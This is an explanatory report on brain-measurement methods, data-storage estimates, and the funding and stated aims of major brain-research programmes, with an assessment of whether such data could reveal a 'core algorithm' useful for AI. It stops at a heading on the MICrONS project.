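# Large-scale brain data collection and its relevance to AI capabilities

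## What is measured in a brain, and what a "core algorithm" would be

Large-scale brain data collection means recording brain activity and mapping brain wiring across thousands or millions of cells at once. Governments, philanthropists and companies fund it, usually for basic science and medicine. Some funders also hope to find the procedure by which brains learn and think, and to use it in artificial intelligence (AI). How realistic that hope is depends partly on what the instruments can measure and partly on what such a procedure would be.

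### Neurons, synapses and regions

Brains process information with neurons, cells that exchange electrical signals. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along another fibre, the axon. When its inputs push its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, the contacts with other neurons, where it usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with experience. Most neuroscientists regard that change as the main physical basis of learning. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, spread more widely and change how whole circuits respond.

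*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for modelling entire brains, puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons and the mouse brain at about 70 million. About 16 billion of the human neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet that perception, language and planning depend on. Another 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. The remaining regions have fewer than a billion in total. They include the subcortical regions that matter most for this subject: the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and the hypothalamus and brainstem, which regulate hunger, sleep, fear and other drives.

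### Three scales of measurement

At the nano scale, researchers look at synapses and molecules. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, and an ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, so the standard instrument is the electron microscope. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice. Software then follows every fibre from one slice to the next. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images at a spacing of 20 nanometres, so even a low error rate can leave a neuron cut in two or fused with its neighbour, and people have to proofread the tracing. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, usually synapse by synapse. The methods are called connectomics.

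Jain and Lichtman, who both make brain maps from electron micrographs, point out in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026) that receptors, ion channels and neuromodulators are largely invisible in these images, although they help determine what a connection does. Expansion microscopy partly solves this problem. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue's molecules apart evenly. After roughly sixteenfold expansion, a light microscope can separate details that were about 20 nanometres apart in the original tissue, and fluorescent labels can mark chosen proteins at the same time.

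The micro scale covers single cells and local circuits. Most work at this scale is functional recording, which means measuring what living neurons do over time. Electrodes pick up the voltage of nearby spikes directly. Neuropixels, a widely used silicon probe, has 960 recording sites along a thin shank, of which 384 can operate at once. Calcium imaging uses light instead. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, then film the cells through a window in the skull. The glow lags behind the spikes. One common version of the protein takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and 150 to lose half of it, so spikes in quick succession blur together. A newer method, voltage imaging, uses proteins that respond to the voltage itself.

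At the meso scale, between brain regions, the main structural method is tracing. Researchers label some neurons with a dye or a virus and see where their axons go. One recent microscope scanned whole mouse brains, enlarged threefold, in 24 hours per colour. Its resolution was high enough to follow long axons but far too low to reconstruct the dense wiring around them. Population imaging measures activity at this scale. Functional ultrasound, for instance, tracks the blood flow that follows neural activity, in patches about a tenth of a millimetre wide.

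The familiar methods of human brain research fall at the coarse end of this range or beyond it. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also tracks blood, usually in cubes a few millimetres on a side. Even a one-millimetre cube combines signals from tens of thousands of neurons. The blood signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so a single image can reflect more than twenty spoken words. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the voltages that the brain's electrical currents produce on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same currents produce outside the head. Both can follow changes in brain activity within a fraction of a second, but they locate that activity less precisely than fMRI does.

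The table compares the main methods, with figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Method | Finest detail | Speed | Largest coverage | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Parts of a synapse | None (a still image) | Whole brains of flies and larval fish; about 1 mm³ in mammals | Dead, sliced tissue |
| Electrodes | Single neurons | Single spikes | Hundreds to a few thousand neurons | Probes in the brain |
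| Calcium imaging | Single neurons | About 2 images a second at the largest scale | About 1 million neurons in mouse cortex | Added genes; usually a window in the skull |
| Voltage imaging | Single neurons | Hundreds of images a second | Tens of thousands of neurons in larval fish | Added genes or dyes; strong light |
| Functional ultrasound | About 0.1 mm | About 0.4 seconds, on top of the delay in blood flow | Large parts of a brain | Often a window in the skull |
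| fMRI | About 1 mm | About 10 seconds | Whole human brain | Lying still in a scanner |
| EEG | 1 cm or more | 250 to over 1,000 readings a second | Mostly the outer cortex | Electrodes on the scalp |

### Why no method does everything

*Three-dimensional voltage imaging in live larval zebrafish brains* explains that a microscope can collect only so many photons from a sample in a given time, so optical methods can gain finer detail only by giving up speed or signal quality. This limit affects voltage imaging most. According to *Methods, trade-offs and opportunities in high-speed optical microscopy for neural voltage imaging* (2025), voltage imaging typically needs more than 300 frames a second, and preferably a thousand or more, which leaves little time to gather light for each frame. Brighter illumination helps, but it bleaches the fluorescent proteins sooner, which shortens the recording,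 and it can damage the tissue.

Electrodes don't have that limit, but each probe records only the cells around it, and adding probes causes more injury. Recording is even more restricted in people. Surgeons have recorded up to about a hundred neurons at once from a single Neuropixels insertion, typically for ten to twenty minutes during an operation the patient already needed.

Nobody has yet recorded every spike of every neuron in any whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues used a threshold of 90 per cent of an animal's neurons, recorded simultaneously and spike by spike, and found in September 2025 that no experiment had met it, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have come closest since then, in *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*. They filmed about 85 per cent of the brain's volume 200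 times a second. After discarding areas spoiled by moving blood cells, they kept usable signals from 12,935 to 19,039 probable neurons per fish, at most about a quarter of the total. Two hundred frames a second is also below the usual minimum for voltage imaging, so the recording may miss or distort some spikes in the neurons it covers.

Mammalian brains are much harder to record. Brain tissue scatters light, which limits single-cell imaging in a mouse to roughly the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues see no current or easily foreseeable technology that could record all of a mouse's neurons at once. Wiring maps don't face this limit because they are made from dead tissue, which stays still for as long as the imaging takes. Complete wiring maps of mammalian brains will therefore probably arrive long before complete recordings, and researchers studying how these brains compute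 will have to infer much of their activity from their structure.

### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

A wiring map of a mammalian brain takes a very large amount of data. In 2025 the MICrONS project, which a US intelligence research agency funded to improve machine learning, published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team cut the block into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, and photographed nearly all of them at a resolution of about 4 nanometres. The imaging took five electron microscopes six months. The news outlet KION put the resulting data at 1.6 petabytes, or 1.6 million gigabytes.

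That figure follows from the size of a voxel (a pixel with depth), which measures about 4 × 4 × 40 nanometres, or 640 cubic nanometres. A cubic millimetre is 10¹⁸ cubic nanometres, so it contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ voxels, which take up 1.6 petabytes at one byte each. Bae and colleagues give 2 petabytes for the raw images, probably because neighbouring photographs overlap before software stitches them together.

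A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, and a human brain about 1.2 million. Multiplying by these volumes gives the first column of figures below. The other two columns are based on Zanichelli and colleagues' assumptions that each voxel is a cube and takes up two bytes. An exabyte is a thousand petabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes.

| Volume | At 1.6 petabytes per mm³ | 10-nanometre cubes | 25-nanometre cubes |
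|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm³ | 1.6 petabytes | 2 petabytes | 0.13 petabytes |
| Mouse brain | 0.8 exabytes | 1 exabyte | 64 petabytes |
| Human brain | 1.9 zettabytes | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes | 128 to 180 exabytes |

The totals depend heavily on resolution, because a voxel 2.5 times as wide takes up nearly 16 times the volume. The last column is optimistic because 25 nanometres is coarser than the 10 to 20 that connectomics researchers usually ask for. One compression method shrinks electron-microscope images by up to 128 times without spoiling the later tracing of neurons, which would bring the mouse total down to about 8 petabytes. Storage alone is thus unlikely to prevent a mouse connectome. Imaging time is a bigger commitment, because twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, each scanning with 91 beams in parallel, would need about four years of continuous work. For a human brain, Zanichelli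 and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes running for a decade.

### What "core algorithm" means

Having all these images and recordings might not reveal the procedure the brain follows. The usual way to frame this problem comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system works out and why, which for a system that adds two numbers is their sum. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the numbers and what steps it takes, such as writing them in decimal digits and adding from the right, carrying when necessary. The implementation level covers the physical parts that perform the steps, whether transistors, gears or a child with a pencil. A complete photograph of a calculator's circuits belongs to the implementation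 level, and a person could have one without working out the carrying rule.

The "core algorithm" of the brain is the supposed general procedure by which the brain, especially the cortex, learns and computes. It belongs to Marr's algorithmic level and appeals to AI researchers because a procedure that neurons carry out might also run on computer chips. Brain data consist almost entirely of facts about implementation, so researchers have to infer the algorithm from them.

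The distance between the levels is open to dispute. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024), a review of what neuroscience could do for AI safety, warns that a detailed physical simulation would be very inefficient to run, but also that relying on the upper levels alone may miss details that matter. *In Silico*, a commentary on brain modelling, similarly cautions that a model built on connections alone may be severely limited, because ion channels and neuromodulators can change what the same wiring computes.

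### Four things brain data might reveal

The phrase "the algorithm" is also too vague. It covers at least four things that people hope to extract from brain data, and a language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, has a counterpart to each.

One is architecture, the overall plan of which parts exist and how they connect. In a language model, this is the arrangement of layers that engineers choose before training. In a brain, it includes the layers of the cortex, the kinds of neuron in them, and the loops between cortex, thalamus and other regions. Tracing studies and connectomes provide the most direct evidence about it.

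A connectome also contains traces of the brain's learned parameters, which are the strengths of its connections, because the size of a synapse gives some indication of its strength. But a connectome comes from one animal, and the connection strengths reflect that animal's life as well as its genes. Copying them would at best reproduce what that one mouse or person had learned, much as copying a language model's parameters reproduces only that model.

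The learning algorithm is the rule by which connection strengths change with experience. Language models are trained with gradient descent, a method that calculates how each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. Researchers have not settled whether brains do anything similar. The brain's learning rule would be the more valuable discovery for AI, because a better rule could train new systems on any material. It is also harder to observe, because a connectome records connections at a single moment and the rule can be seen only in how they change over time. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the rules by which connections change may be as important as the connections themselves, and that the field still largely cannot track the physical changes reliably.

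Finally, reward functions are the built-in signals that define what counts as good or bad for a learner. In AI, engineers write them down or train a separate model to supply them. In animals, researchers trace many of them to the steering subsystem, the mostly inborn circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem that seem to generate drives and reward signals. These circuits lie too deep for single-cell imaging through the top of a mouse's brain to reach. Mineault and colleagues discuss inferring the brain's reward functions indirectly as well, from behaviour and comparisons between species.

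### One algorithm or many

The main reason to expect a single general procedure is that the cortex looks much the same everywhere. Most of it has six layers, and each layer has similar kinds of neurons with similar connections, whether the area handles sight, touch or speech. In the 1950s the American physiologist Vernon Mountcastle found that neurons stacked above one another in a cat's touch cortex tend to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. In a 1978 essay he concluded that the cortex consists of one basic circuit, repeated many times, and that its areas do different jobs because they receive different inputs. If he was right, working out the procedure in one small area would explain most of how the other areas work.

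Rewiring experiments lend the idea some support. In work reported in 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology diverted the optic fibres of newborn ferrets into the pathway to the auditory cortex. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual cortex do, although their layout was less orderly. The result suggests that input strongly shapes what a cortical area becomes, but it does not identify the learning rule or show that every area uses the same one.

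The main reason to doubt that there is a core algorithm is the variety of neurons and circuits in the brain. Jain and Lichtman note that even a fruit fly may have more than a thousand types of neuron, each with its own shape, gene activity and connection rules. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains basket cells, chandelier cells, Martinotti cells and other inhibitory types, which target different parts of neighbouring cells. Cortical circuits also vary between species. In one study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, neurons in macaque cortex received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than their mouse counterparts. The cerebellum and the steering subsystem have circuits quite unlike those of the cortex, so a procedure for the cortex might be only one of several that an intelligent animal needs.

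A single learning rule could run on a circuit with many specialised components, so variety of parts does not rule out a common procedure. It does weaken the argument that brain areas share a procedure because they look alike. Areas that look alike under a light microscope may differ at their synapses, and similar circuits can carry out different computations, just as one chip can run different programs. Detailed comparisons of the synapses in distant areas of one brain would help settle the matter, but as of late 2025 the largest synapse-level maps from mammals covered only a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex and a cubic millimetre of one person's temporal lobe.

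## Who pays for brain data, how much, and for what stated purpose

Governments pay for most large-scale brain research. The Astera Institute is the most open of the private sponsors about hoping that this research will lead to new kinds of AI. It is a California nonprofit with a team working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most tasks as well as people can.

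| Programme | Sum and period | Per year | What it measures | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAIN Initiative (US government) | About $2.5 billion, 2022–2026 | $321–680 million | Mainly cells and circuits | New tools and a moving picture of the brain; eventually treatments |
| Human Brain Project (EU) | About €600 million, 2013–2023 | About €60 million ($70 million) | Molecules to whole brain | Understand the brain by modelling it in a computer |
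| China Brain Project | About 5 billion yuan planned, 2021–2025 | About $150 million | Cells to whole brains, including monkeys | Explain cognition; treat disease; brain-inspired AI |
| Brain/MINDS (Japan) | About 40 billion yen planned, from 2014 | About $35 million | Cells to regions, mainly in marmosets | Understand human brain disorders |
| Allen Institute (private) | Yearly pledge made in 2013 | $60 million | Genes, cell types and connections | Public atlases and basic knowledge |
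| Janelia (Howard Hughes Medical Institute) | Yearly pledge made in 2013 | At least $30 million | Synapses and circuits, especially in flies | How circuits work; new instruments |
| Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain | No published total, 2014–2025 | Unknown | Populations of neurons across regions | How neurons together produce cognition |
| Astera, neuroscience | Over $600 million, a decade from 2025 | Over $60 million | Single neurons, in large numbers | Explain conscious experience and intelligence; a new framework for AGI |
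| Astera, AGI | Over $1 billion, a decade from 2026 | Over $100 million | Nothing directly | Brain-inspired AGI |

These figures are only roughly comparable. Congress approved the American sums, the European figure is the project's final cost, and the Chinese and Japanese figures are planned spending. The Allen Institute and Janelia pledges come from the White House announcement of the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013 and cover only work related to it, so they understate what the two institutes spend. Astera's sums are promises that depend on one donor's fortune.

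Even so, the ranking by yearly budget is fairly clear. The BRAIN Initiative's is the largest, even after deep cuts. Astera's two programmes together would spend about as much per year as China planned to, and its neuroscience programme alone about as much as the Human Brain Project did.

### Treatments or an account of intelligence

Japan's project is the most focused on medicine. Its full name ends in "for Disease Studies", and its researchers mainly study the marmoset, a small monkey whose brain is more like a human's than a mouse brain is. China's planners describe their project as "one body, two wings", where the body is research on how the brain produces cognition and the wings are brain disease and brain-inspired computing. China's is the only government in the table that has made AI a main goal of its brain programme from the start, although the Human Brain Project was also meant to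 improve computers.

The private institutes mostly want to explain how brains work, and promise neither cures nor AI. Simons Foundation's *Why We Need Computation to Understand the Brain* says that the mathematician and investor Jim Simons wanted to know what was happening in his own brain when he thought about a maths problem. His foundation's collaboration supported more than 100 investigators. It also helped pay for the International Brain Laboratory, in which 22 laboratories recorded 300,000 neurons across the brains of mice doing a single task. The laboratories finished this brain-wide map in 2023 and made the data public.

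The BRAIN Initiative's purpose is harder to classify. It belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and NIH expects its new tools "ultimately" to lead to treatments. But some of its grant calls have little to do with medicine. Mollick, in *The NIH BRAIN Theories, Models and Methods Program Application Information*, tells applicants that theories using disease or treatment qualify only if they help to explain brain circuits. NJIT's *Integrative Team-Research BRAIN Circuits Program* describes another call, for teams that will study how the nervous system "gives rise to mental experience and behavior". A researcher looking for the brain's core algorithm could apply to either call.

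A mission statement is therefore weak evidence of what scientists will do with the money. It shows how a sponsor justifies the spending to the people whose support it needs, which for a health agency means legislators who want cures. The rules of a grant call are better evidence because applicants have to follow them. A budget shows how much a sponsor will risk on an aim and roughly how many microscopes, probes and salaries it can pay for. But a large budget and a clear mission, both of which the Human Brain Project had, don't show that the method will work.

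### The Human Brain Project and the Allen Institute

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019). Markram already led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was building a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex. In January 2013 the European Commission chose his much larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, for a ten-year programme with a headline budget of €1 billion, including money it expected from national governments and partner institutions.

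Scientific American's *Big Neuroscience*, published a few weeks after the award, quotes Markram calling the future model the "most powerful flight simulator ever built". It was to show every cell and connection inside the skull. The article also gives the main objection, which is that much of what scientists believed about molecules, cells and circuits was incomplete or wrong, so a model that stacked one assumption on another might turn into "an elaborate software fantasy world". Markram answered that programmers can always correct software when new experimental results come in. That is true, but somebody has to do the experiments, and his answer doesn't explain how anyone would notice that a model with billions of adjustable parts was wrong.

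The project's leaders dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, from its core plan. In protest, more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission in 2014, and hundreds more soon added their names. They criticised the project's narrow scientific approach and a few people's control of the money, and threatened a boycott. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015. The project then replaced the three-person executive committee that Markram led and turned towards shared infrastructure, including brain atlases, databases and computing tools now called EBRAINS.

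The Human Brain Project had involved around 500 scientists and €600 million by the time it closed in September 2023, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. It produced useful tools and maps but did not simulate a human brain.

The Allen Institute chose a more modest goal and reached it. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the institute in Seattle in 2003 with $100 million. Its first product was an atlas showing where in the mouse brain each of about 20,000 genes is active. The staff finished it in 2006 and put it online for free. A similar atlas of the human brain followed, and in 2014 the institute published a map of the long-range connections in the mouse brain, based on tracing experiments. Neuroscientists still use these atlases to find out which cells and connections a region contains.

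Part of the difference was management. The Allen Institute had one donor and a permanent staff who repeated the same procedure thousands of times, while the Human Brain Project divided its money among more than a hundred institutions. The goals probably mattered more. The mouse atlas team already knew how to stain a slice of brain for one gene when they started, and they could count how many genes remained. For the Human Brain Project, nobody knew which details a simulated brain needed or what would count as success.

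The Allen Institute showed that a well-run organisation can deliver a map on time, but it didn't try to derive a theory of intelligence from one, so its success offers limited encouragement to anyone who wants an algorithm. In 2013 Christof Koch, then the institute's chief scientist, pointed out that researchers had known the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* for decades and were still trying to work out its basic functioning. A sponsor that promises to find the brain's core algorithm has taken on an open-ended problem more like Markram's, even if it collects its data as efficiently as the Allen Institute did.

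### The BRAIN Initiative's shrinking budget

The planners of the American programme, which they called the Brain Activity Map in early 2013, originally wanted to record everything that happens along particular circuits. John Donoghue, a Brown University neuroscientist who helped to plan it, said that researchers had no way to watch hundreds to millions of neurons coordinating their activity. "Once we have the tools, we can do the experiments," he told Scientific American, adding that the experiments would then drive theory.

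The programme has a fair record against that plan, because researchers now have tools that follow thousands of neurons or more at once. It is less certain how much of this is due to the BRAIN Initiative, because other sponsors also paid for some of the instruments, including Neuropixels. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023* measured, among other things, how often other scientists cite the work that the programme funded. One of its reviewers objected that it had no comparison group of other funded grants. Work funded by any competitive grant will probably attract more citations than average, so a high count is little evidence of what this programme in particular achieved.

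The NIH BRAIN Initiative has two sources of money. Congress votes a base sum each year through the budgets of ten NIH institutes and centres. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added a ten-year supplement, in yearly amounts that Congress fixed in advance and that rise and fall sharply. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, from the Society for Neuroscience's notice *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

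| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

In 2023, the programme's best-funded year, Congress cut the base by about half when the supplement jumped. It didn't restore the base when the supplement fell again, and within two years total funding had dropped by 53 per cent. NIH cancelled some planned grant calls, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Notices of change for select BRAIN Initiative funding opportunities* (2024).

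The 2026 budget is a third higher than that of 2025, but it may not pay for a third more research. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in 'bad' NIH funding bill* (2026) explains that NIH can now pay for several years of a grant at once. Each grant then takes more out of a single year's budget, so fewer researchers get one. This practice contributed to a 37 per cent fall in the number of neuroscience grants that NIH awarded in 2025. Jeremy Berg, a former director of an NIH institute, called it "sort of a de facto way of cutting the NIH". NIH had also lost many staff, and in January 2026 13 of its 27 institutes and centres had only acting directors.

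Applicants have also had less time. On 31 August 2026 NIH announced a programme offering around $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators, and gave them 38 days to apply. "A month is crazy," a former grant recipient said in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). NIH asks each team to coordinate closely and share data internally. A group that has never worked together can't easily plan that in five weeks, so short deadlines favour existing teams. The Senate Appropriations Committee has since directed agencies to allow at least 60 days for most grants where practicable.

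The Cures Act supplement ended with fiscal year 2026. If Congress leaves the base unchanged, the programme's funding will fall 45 per cent to $234 million. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million, the same as the 2022 base. Congress hadn't decided on the amount by early December 2026, two months into the new fiscal year. According to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the stopgap law that keeps agencies running expires on 11 December.

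Private money won't easily replace a loss of $195 million a year, which is more than three times what Astera has promised for neuroscience. As federal funding shrinks, sponsors with definite views about intelligence also account for a larger share of what remains, so their aims matter more.

### Astera

In December 2025, the Astera Institute added a neuroscience program and promised it more than $600 million over ten years (*Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program*, 2025). Tsao is known for showing how neurons in the monkey brain represent faces. Jed McCaleb, who founded the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, set up Astera in 2020 with his wife, the biologist Seemay Chou. The institute has had an AGI team, called Obelisk, since its first year.

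Tsao hypothesizes that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as a language makes endless sentences from a limited stock of words. Her team will first record large numbers of neurons while animals see and do many different things, and use the recordings to guess the units and rules. It will then stimulate neurons in patterns that those rules predict will produce a particular perception, and test whether they do. Recordings alone can show only that a pattern accompanies the sight of an apple. If imposing the pattern makes an animal behave as if it saw an apple, the pattern is much more likely to be part of the brain's code. But an animal can't describe its experience, which may be one reason Astera eventually wants to work with people too.

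The announcement says that the compositional framework "remains a hypothesis", which is more careful than Markram's wording in 2009. Other passages are less careful, saying that the work would provide "a new framework for AGI" and could lead to AI systems "orders of magnitude more efficient" and "naturally aligned with human cognition". The supporting argument is that the brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts and learns from little data. This shows that such efficiency is physically possible, but not that Tsao's experiments will reveal where it comes from or that its cause would carry over to computer chips.

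The AGI side followed in February 2026, when Dileep George left Google DeepMind to lead it. George had earlier co-founded Numenta, which built AI on theories of the cortex, and Vicarious, whose software solved the distorted-text tests that websites use to keep out bots. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, argues that almost all AI research pursues one design, the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and so neglects alternatives. He also lists abilities that AI systems lacked, including long-term planning, continuous learning from experience and learning from a handful of examples. The claim about planning has become less convincing, since AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but the claims about continuous learning and learning from few examples are stronger.

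The two teams are supposed to help each other, with findings about the brain suggesting designs for AI and engineering problems suggesting new experiments. Astera Institute's *Understanding and engineering consciousness*, which sets out the neuroscience team's current programme, adds that running brain-inspired models in varied, realistic situations would be the sharpest test of the team's theories. This is a sensible reason to put the teams together, because a theory of the brain that can't be used to build a working machine is probably incomplete.

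But their agendas overlap only partly. George's team wants to know how an agent keeps adapting, works out which of its actions earned a reward, and organises its memories. Those are mostly questions about learning. Tsao's team studies how a brain that has already learned represents objects, thoughts and the self. If it succeeds, it could reveal a useful format for knowledge without revealing the learning algorithm that produces it. Tsao's team also now puts consciousness first. The December 2025 announcement listed new approaches to AI as the first benefit of the research, whereas the current programme describes the "ultimate mission" as taking consciousness "from evolved to engineered".

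McCaleb's announcement leaves it unclear whether the two sums overlap. It says that Astera will support "this effort" with over $1 billion, just after mentioning George's work alongside Tsao, so the billion could include the neuroscience. *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint For AI* (Forbes, 2026), by Anna Tong, reports that McCaleb pledged $600 million for neuroscience "on top of the $1 billion AGI effort". The Forbes account is more likely to be right because Tong interviewed both McCaleb and George. If so, the total is at least $1.6 billion, or about $160 million a year.

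Forbes estimates McCaleb's fortune at $3.9 billion, so he has promised about two-fifths of it. He made his money in cryptocurrency, whose prices can halve within a year, and he also funds a space-station company. He could run short of money more easily than a government, which can draw on taxes, or he could change his mind. Governments also cut research funding, as happened recently with the BRAIN Initiative.

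Astera has promised to publish its work. Its neuroscience team will share results, data, code and methods as they come, and only outside traditional journals. The institute expects this to make the results faster and more useful, but the work will miss the peer review that journals arrange before publication unless Astera finds a substitute. On AGI, McCaleb writes that progress is "better served by distributed work across the field than by locking insights away". Any AI company could therefore use anything Astera discovers, whatever the company's attitude to safety.

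### How small these sums are beside AI spending

Brain research is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The yearly figures in the first table add up to less than $1 billion, counting the BRAIN Initiative at its 2026 level and including some programmes that have ended. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $52.5 billion for 2024, mostly on servers and data centres, and the industry has spent more since. At that rate, Alphabet spent the equivalent of Astera's combined yearly budget in a little over a day. AMI, a new AI laboratory founded by the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, raised $1 billion in its first round of funding, as much as McCaleb has committed to AGI for a decade.

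The comparison is rough, since data centres serve customers as well as researchers, but it suggests that leading AI companies don't yet expect much from brain data. They could fund the whole field with a small part of their budgets if they thought it would lead to the next big improvement, and they mostly haven't. They could be wrong, or they could be waiting for others to pay for research that everybody can then use.

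A small budget also doesn't rule out a large effect. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017, and other companies then spent billions developing it. An idea from neuroscience could spread the same way, especially if Astera published it. But a neuroscientist may need years to collect the data behind a single idea, whereas the transformer's inventors could test their design within days on standard translation tasks.

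Budgets limit which data a sponsor can buy. Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026) describes a plan by Moritz Helmstaedter, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, to map every synapse in a human brain within ten years. He estimates the cost at $10 billion to $20 billion. The lower figure equals more than 60 years of Astera's combined spending, or 23 years of the BRAIN Initiative at its 2026 level. No sponsor in the table could pay for the plan alone without a much larger budget.

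### Markowitz's billion-dollar institute

In The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, David Markowitz argues that the field needs a new kind of institution as well as more money. He managed the MICrONS programme, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. His main example is the wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024. Scientists at Janelia had imaged the brain, MICrONS had paid for tools to trace the wiring, and the BRAIN Initiative supported the analysis. Markowitz says the map "almost didn't happen" because nobody had planned this combination.

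He argues that NIH isn't designed for large, risky projects that last many years, and that the Allen Institute and Janelia are too narrow and aren't set up to turn discoveries about intelligence quickly into AI. He proposes a private institute with hundreds of researchers at several sites. It would have its own scientists and engineers, pay outside teams to work towards fixed milestones, and judge staff by their impact rather than how many papers they publish. It would need at least $1 billion to start. Individual projects, such as recording every cell in a brain during complex behaviour, would cost perhaps $100 million each.

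The institute would also start companies and keep shares in them. Markowitz reports that MICrONS researchers founded 12 companies, which raised $170 million from investors and have so far sold for $350 million. He expects the new institute to support itself within a decade. He also predicts it could map the circuits behind decision-making in several species within five years, and then use the principles it found to "rapidly develop language models with improved reasoning capabilities".

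He has a good case about organisation. A whole-brain map takes years of steady engineering, which doesn't fit a doctorate or a three-year grant, and the BRAIN Initiative's budget has shown how unreliable yearly public funding can be. A recent White House report, quoted in Neurotech Futures, makes a similar argument about mapping mammalian brains. But the fly map doesn't prove that one institute would have done better. Three sponsors with separate aims produced it, and each could take a risk that the others had declined. The Human Brain Project shows the danger of central leadership, because leaders with a mistaken plan can misdirect the whole budget.

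Markowitz's financial argument is weaker. The $350 million went to the companies' owners, and the $170 million that investors put in must be subtracted to calculate the profit. If an institute had owned a fifth of every company, it would have received about $70 million, less than the cost of one of the projects he has in mind. He also doesn't say what the companies sold. A company that starts from brain mapping can make better microscopes or image software without using any principle of how the brain computes, so the $350 million is poor evidence that such principles are valuable to AI.

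The need to earn money could also distort the science. George prefers philanthropy for this reason. He told Forbes that start-ups have to worry about the next round of funding "and the next demo that will drive the fundraise". An institute that depended on its spin-off companies would face some of the same pressure and have a reason to keep valuable findings secret, which Astera has promised not to do.

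The scientific predictions are the most doubtful part. Recording every cell in a fly or a larval fish may be feasible for $100 million, but experts on brain emulation see no foreseeable way to do it in a mouse. Markowitz also says little about how a map of a decision circuit would lead to a better language model. Researchers would have to work out what the circuit computes, find something in it that AI engineers don't already know, and show that it still helps in a system built on quite different hardware. Meanwhile, AI companies have greatly improved their models' reasoning without such a map.

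More data may not bring the missing theory either. In Nautilus' *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis*, a neuroscientist says that technology has made it easy to gather "behemoth datasets", but doubts that understanding has kept pace. Markowitz could reply that his institute would employ permanent data-analysis teams, which few university laboratories can afford. Those teams would help if the problem is a shortage of labour, but much less if nobody yet knows what to look for.

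Funders can test parts of his idea for much less than $1 billion through focused research organisations. These are temporary nonprofits that each build one tool or dataset, typically with $50 million to $100 million over five to seven years. Convergent Research, which starts such organisations, has put $400 million into about a dozen of them, according to Neurotech Futures. One is E11 Bio, which is developing cheaper ways to map a mouse brain by enlarging the tissue and giving each neuron its own protein "bar code". If it fails, its sponsors lose one project but learn something about the method. Success would make brain maps cheaper, though someone would still need to work out what they mean.

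## MICrONS: brain mapping paid for to improve machine learning

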